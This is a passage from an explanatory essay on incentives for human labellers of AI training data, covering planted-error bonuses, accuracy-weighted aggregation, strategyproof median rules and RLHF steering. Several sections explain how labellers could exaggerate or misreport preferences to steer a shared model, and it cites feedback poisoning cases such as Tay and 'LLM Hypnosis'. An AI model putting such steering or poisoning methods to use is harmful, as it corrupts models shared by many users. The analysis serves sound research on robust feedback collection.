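More elaborate payment rules can slow this growth but can't stop it. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on observed accuracy and rises with it, the payment needed to keep workers checking grows without limit as p approaches zero. For workers who care only about average pay, this payment must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). The proof also covers pay based on ordinary gold questions, and pay for agreeing with other workers when there is a correct answer.

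Their remedy is to plant wrong suggestions in a small, random share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for correcting them. In the example, planting an error in one task in twenty and paying 20 dollars for each correction makes checking worth a dollar per task on average, however accurate the AI normally is. Workers can't tell which suggestions are planted without checking them, especially if the project reuses the AI's real past mistakes.

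Yin and colleagues tested the idea with simulated workers on two real datasets. They combined it with a method for choosing which items most needed a human label. Their approach cost about 80% less than the standard methods to estimate public approval of political messages with the same precision, and about 70% less for a question about protein structure. The simulated workers responded to incentives exactly as the theory assumes, so real savings could be smaller.

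The method also works for preference labels when one response contains an error the project knows about. A labelling tool could recommend a response with an invented legal citation and pay the labeller for rejecting it. If she secretly uses her own chatbot, the project can't alter the chatbot's suggestions, so it has to find comparisons that chatbots get wrong. This becomes harder as chatbots improve.

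Planted errors can't check labels on questions of taste. If the tool suggests that the labeller prefers the terse answer about sourdough, only she knows whether the suggestion is wrong. She could rely on a chatbot that predicts most people's tastes well instead of reading the answers, and the project would learn nothing about her own tastes.

### Giving accurate workers more influence

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, reward workers with influence over the training data. Their examples are questions with answers that emerge later, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is idle. Each worker reports how likely one of two responses is to be right. The platform averages the reports, counting each according to the worker's current weight, and trains a language model on the result. When the truth arrives,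 the platform multiplies each worker's weight by

1 − α × (the average squared error of her reports)

where α is a small number that sets how quickly weights change. Every weight falls over time, but an accurate worker's falls more slowly, so her share of the total grows.

As in the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, squared error rewards honest forecasts. A worker who thinks there is a 60% chance that a channel is idle has an expected squared error of 0.24 if she says so, 0.28 if she exaggerates to 80%, and 0.40 if she claims to be certain.

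Rules that look equally reasonable can reward lying. Hao and Duan give the example of a platform that gives full weight to reports within 0.2 of the truth, half weight to those within 0.5, and none to the rest. The same worker would expect a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 60% but 0.6 from reporting 80%. They also show that a common method that estimates the truth from workers' reports encourages workers to side with the majority.

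The platform doesn't know at the start which worker is best. Hao and Duan prove that over T rounds with N workers, its total squared error will exceed the best single worker's by at most

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

The total can grow, but the average per round shrinks towards zero. For five workers, the guarantee is 0.12 per round after 500 rounds. After 20 rounds it is 0.60, which is useless because a platform that answered "50%" to everything would have an error of only 0.25. The paper gives weekly updates as one possible schedule. On that schedule, 500 rounds would take almost ten years, far longer than labellers usually stay on a project.

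The guarantee describes the worst case, and the method may learn faster in practice. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, the most accurate worker's share reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan also trained versions of GPT-2, a small, old language model, to judge whether radio channels were busy. Over 20 rounds, their method corrected more of the original model's mistakes than the alternatives did. The reports in that test came from radio measurements, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to the incentive.

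This method requires a way to learn the truth afterwards. For traffic, Hao and Duan point to California's network of nearly 40,000 road sensors, whose data reach outside companies only after a delay. If the verified answer is wrong at most 5% of the time, a worker still can't gain by shifting her report more than five percentage points from her real belief. But Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Mechanical Turk, have no such source of verified answers.

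Some preference labels can be checked later. A developer could run the code in two responses, or see which of two forecasts came true. A developer who could easily do this for every comparison would hardly need the labels, so the method is more useful when the developer can verify only a sample or has to wait for the answer. It could then give more weight to labellers who had judged code well, but only when they were judging code, because a good record on code is no evidence that their preferences about tone deserve extra weight.

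Tone itself has no correct answer to check a label against. A developer could use a reviewer's verdict instead, but a labeller would then do best by honestly forecasting how likely the reviewer was to prefer each response, rather than reporting her own preference. The method is also designed to do as well as the single best worker, and it gradually shifts influence towards that person. This makes sense for traffic, where one worker may have a better view of the road, but one labeller's taste in disclaimers shouldn't decide how a shared chatbot writes them.

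Influence is also an odd reward for a contractor who will never use the model, unless the project ties her pay to it. It matters most to people who care what the model learns, but Hao and Duan's proof assumes that workers don't care about this and just want as much weight as possible over the whole period. A worker who wanted to change the model's answers on one subject could build up her weight by reporting honestly for months, then lie about that subject.

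## Labellers who want to steer the finished model

A labeller may care what the finished model tells millions of other people about vaccines or immigration, even if she never uses it herself. Like Boomerang's raters, and unlike the workers in Hao and Duan's proof, she has a stake in the outcome. But everyone shares the model, and she can often pull it closer to her own view by exaggerating her preferences.

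### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose three labellers are setting the usual length of a chatbot's answers, on a scale from 1 (a single sentence) to 10 (an essay). They privately want 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to her own number. If the developer takes the average, honest reports give 5. If the others are honest, the labeller who wants 9 can raise the average to 5.33 by reporting 10, and the one who wants 4 can get 4 by reporting 1. If all three respond as well as they can to each other's exaggerations, they report 1, 1 and 10. The average is then 4, which is a reasonable length, but the developer would think that two of them wanted single sentences.

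The median, or middle report, is 4. It stays at 4 if the labeller who wants 9 asks for 10, or if the one who wants 2 asks for 1. The labeller who wants 9 could change the median only by asking for less than 4, which would shorten answers she already finds too short. Each labeller therefore does best by being honest, whatever the others report, as Ana did in the second-price auction. A rule for combining reports is called strategyproof if it has this property.

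People do exaggerate when their votes are averaged, at least when they can see that it helps them. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on dividing a budget. When votes were averaged and the best strategy was easy to identify, participants cast extreme votes, as theory predicts. Results under a median rule were mixed, so removing the reason to lie may not be enough to make everyone honest.

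### Steering with two-way choices

A labeller who picks between two responses can't ask for a 10, but she can still mislead the developer about the responses she wants to defeat. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, a trained reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative.

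Suppose five labellers compare three responses, A, B and C, in every possible pair. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins eight of its ten comparisons, B wins seven and C wins none. If the two who like B best lie about a pair that doesn't include it, claiming that C is better than A, then A drops to six wins and B ranks first with seven.

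*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, argues that labellers become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their labels. Experiments suggest that this understanding may not be enough. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2008) ran Borda elections in a laboratory and found surprisingly little manipulation, even among people who knew more than others about the group's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when voters could also see how the others had voted, but labellers rarely see each other's labels.

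### What one labeller can do in the worst case

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse labellers who want to move the final model towards their own tastes. They find that neither of two existing methods for handling disagreement between labellers is strategyproof. One method maximises average satisfaction, and the other maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeller.

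Their example for the first method has two labellers and two responses. Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and zero on warmth. Honest labels favour A, because the labellers' total satisfaction is 1 with A and 0.75 with B. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. Her apparent satisfaction with A then falls to zero, so the method switches to B. Her real satisfaction rises by 0.25, while the other labeller's falls by 0.5.

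In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all the value of the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which everyone else mildly prefers one response and she very slightly prefers another. Her preferred response also has more of something nobody cares about, such as bullet points. By claiming to love bullet points as strongly as the method allows, she outweighs everyone else combined. This works only if the others' preferences are very weak, each about a ninety-ninth of the maximum strength if there are 100 labellers.

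### Why no method can fully solve this

Making a method strategyproof can also make the resulting model worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can produce a model k times worse than the best possible one. With ten labellers, the model might achieve only a tenth of the highest possible average satisfaction.

The proof treats labelling as an election in which each possible response is a candidate and each labeller is a voter. A voter gets a satisfaction of 1 from her favourite, just under 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest. If the RLHF method were strategyproof, the matching voting rule would be too.

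Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if at least three candidates can win and voters can rank them in any order, the only rule that nobody can manipulate is a dictatorship, which always elects the same voter's favourite. The alternative is to let only two candidates win, however voters rank the others. Gibbard later showed that when rules can also use chance, the only ones that nobody can manipulate are random mixtures of these two kinds.

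Letting a dictator choose and limiting the choice to two candidates can both give bad results. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite response, but all share the same second choice, which they like almost as much. Picking that response gives a total satisfaction of nearly 10. A dictator's favourite gives little more than 1, because the other nine labellers get almost nothing from it. A rule limited to two candidates might have to choose between responses that nobody likes.

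These are worst cases, and labellers on a real project usually share many preferences. The theorem also assumes that people can rank responses in any order. The median worked for answer length because everyone preferred lengths closer to their own ideal, which rules out many of those orders.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction to extend the median to many qualities at once. Their method has four steps:

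1. Fit a separate reward model to each labeller's answers, with a weight for how much she likes or dislikes each quality.
2. Work out a margin of error for her weights, since they come from a limited number of comparisons.
3. Take the median weight for each quality, considering every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Choose the language model that does best under the least favourable of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.

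Suppose five labellers give warmth weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1, so the model should be warm. If the first labeller exaggerates her weight to −50, the average falls from 0.6 to −9, but the median stays at 1.

The method assumes that a labeller's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the developer can change any one quality without affecting the others. The second assumption is doubtful, since warmth usually takes extra words. If qualities are linked, a labeller might again gain by lying about warmth to get shorter answers. The weighted sum also implies that more of a quality is always better or always worse for a given person, so it can't represent someone who wants medium-length answers if length is one of the qualities.

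If the developer knew every labeller's reported weights exactly, honesty would be each labeller's best policy. With n comparisons per labeller and d qualities, the most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

κ × √(d/n)

where κ is smaller when her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour well. She can't change κ, because it depends on which responses she sees and not on how she labels them. Quadrupling her comparisons halves what she could gain.

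The method also gets close to the best possible model if there are enough labellers and enough labels from each. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the shortfall is at most about

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second, unless each person also labels more. To keep the second term no larger than the first, each of the k labellers must make about k³ comparisons. That means 1,000 each for a panel of ten, and 64,000 each for a team of 40 like InstructGPT's. The method may do much better in practice than this upper limit, but the guarantee suits a small panel better than a large workforce of occasional contributors like HelpSteer3's.

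*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, which limits how much groups of people can gain by misreporting. In the paper's model, each group still does best by naming its real favourite.

### Choosing a direction but not a strength

Ordinary RLHF may already be close to strategyproof when labellers have clear preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study the standard practice of pooling everyone's labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller who privately scores a terse response 1 point higher than a warm one picks the terse one 73% of the time. If she picks it more often, she appears to care more and the model becomes terser. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that she always gains by exaggerating further.

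If she really does prefer the warm response on some days, clicking the terse one on those days is dishonest. But if she sometimes clicks the warm one by mistake, being more consistent improves her labels.

When labellers always pick the side they prefer, they cannot exaggerate, because each label records only which side they chose, not how strongly they prefer it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof in this limit, provided the training comparisons match the choices the finished model will face. If each labeller has the same share of the labels on every question, the model does as well for everyone, on average, as one that picks a labeller at random for each question and answers as she would. A labeller who votes against her own view only makes her preferred answer less likely.

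Real labellers come close to this limit when they feel strongly. With a score gap of 3, an honest labeller already picks the response she prefers 95% of the time. Projects that also ask how much better a response is give a labeller who wants to steer the model another way to exaggerate, since she can call every response she favours "much better". A project worried about steering could ask only which of two responses is better.

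This result seems to contradict the Borda example, where two labellers gained by claiming that C was better than A, but the model uses the scores differently in the two cases. Suppose those two labellers get a satisfaction of 10 from B, 6 from A and 0 from C. If the chatbot always gives the top-scoring response, lying raises their satisfaction from 6 to 10. Suppose instead that it draws two of the three responses at random and picks each with a probability equal to the share of labellers who preferred it to the other. With honest labels, it gives A eight times in 15 and B seven times, for an average satisfaction of 7.9. After the lie, it gives A six times in 15, B seven times and C twice, and their average satisfaction falls to 7.1.

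Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof covers the second kind of chatbot. Reinforcement learning that pushes hard towards high scores makes a model more like the first kind, so it may give labellers a reason to lie again.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be unfair. If 70 users slightly like emojis and 30 rely on screen readers that read each one aloud, counting only whether each user wants emojis favours the 70. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that almost all the achievable satisfaction can be lost when a minority cares intensely and the majority hardly cares. They found much smaller losses in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, because the data didn't have this pattern.

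Strategyproofness also doesn't protect a model from the people who run the project. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) describes how someone who assigns comparisons could steer a model even if every labeller is honest. Its example has two people who can each judge one response, about health or politics. Suppose one is strict about health and lenient about politics, and the other is the reverse. The organiser can make the labels strict on both subjects or lenient on both by choosing who judges which response. Each person contributes one honest label either way, so counting labels wouldn't reveal the difference.

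### Would a paid labeller bother?

Most labellers have too little influence to steer a model much. InstructGPT's 40 or so labellers supplied an average of about 2.5% of the labels each, but the average HelpSteer3 contributor supplied less than 0.02%. Labellers also may not know which model they are training.

These averages understate what a labeller could do on a narrow subject. A handful of people might supply most of the labels about one country's politics, particularly in a less common language. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few hundred pieces of user feedback could sometimes change what a shared model treated as fact. People can also act together. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours of its launch.

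There appears to be no documented case of a paid labeller misreporting preferences to move a model towards a particular view. In a similar case, Cox's anonymous contractor sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, but did so to damage the model rather than to steer it towards a view.

The best evidence that people will try to steer an AI system comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to offers from a 10-dollar pot. Those who heard that their choices would train an AI they would meet later rejected more offers of 3 dollars or less than a control group did. In a second experiment with 335 people, those who heard that only other people would meet the AI they trained rejected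 low offers about as often as those who expected to meet it themselves.

This shows that people will give up money to influence a model they won't use, but the participants gave up very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a 3-dollar offer cost them 0.6 cents on average. Labellers are in a similar position, since they lose nothing by steering unless a reviewer objects. The groups training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam, which the control group didn't, so some participants may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched.

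Later experiments suggest that people do this more from a sense of fairness than from calculation. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people who had trained an AI kept up their new behaviour after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers found that people rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more both immediately and later.

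A labeller acting on similar feelings might choose the answer she thinks an AI ought to give over the one she would like to hear. The woman with the café plan did this when she clicked the warning about rent, and her misreport improved the shared model. Steering can therefore help other users, but a labeller who is wrong about what is good for them could do harm with equally good intentions.

### When one label affects two models

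A labeller who uses the model she helps to train can become more or less honest as a result, depending on who else shares it. If she wants answers of length 4 and her labels shape only her own assistant, she does best by asking for 4. If a shared model uses the average of her report and two honest reports of 2 and 9, she does best by asking for 1, which brings the average to 4.

When the same label affects both models, the two incentives conflict, but they are not equally strong. Suppose her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from 4, and she cares equally about both models. With three labellers, she would ask for 3.7. With 100 labellers whose average is 5, she would ask for 3.99, because exaggerating more would barely change the shared model but would make her own worse. A personal assistant could therefore discourage her from exaggerating in the shared data, unless she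 cared far more about the shared model.

Boomerang-style feedback wouldn't discourage a labeller who uses her assistant only for recipes from lying in comparisons about immigration, since she wouldn't see the resulting answers. Boomerang's ratings also affected other requesters, because the system used a worker's average rating when a requester had never rated that worker. A requester could have tried to keep a good worker for herself by giving a low rating to put others off. But that worker would then have been among the last to see the requester's next project.
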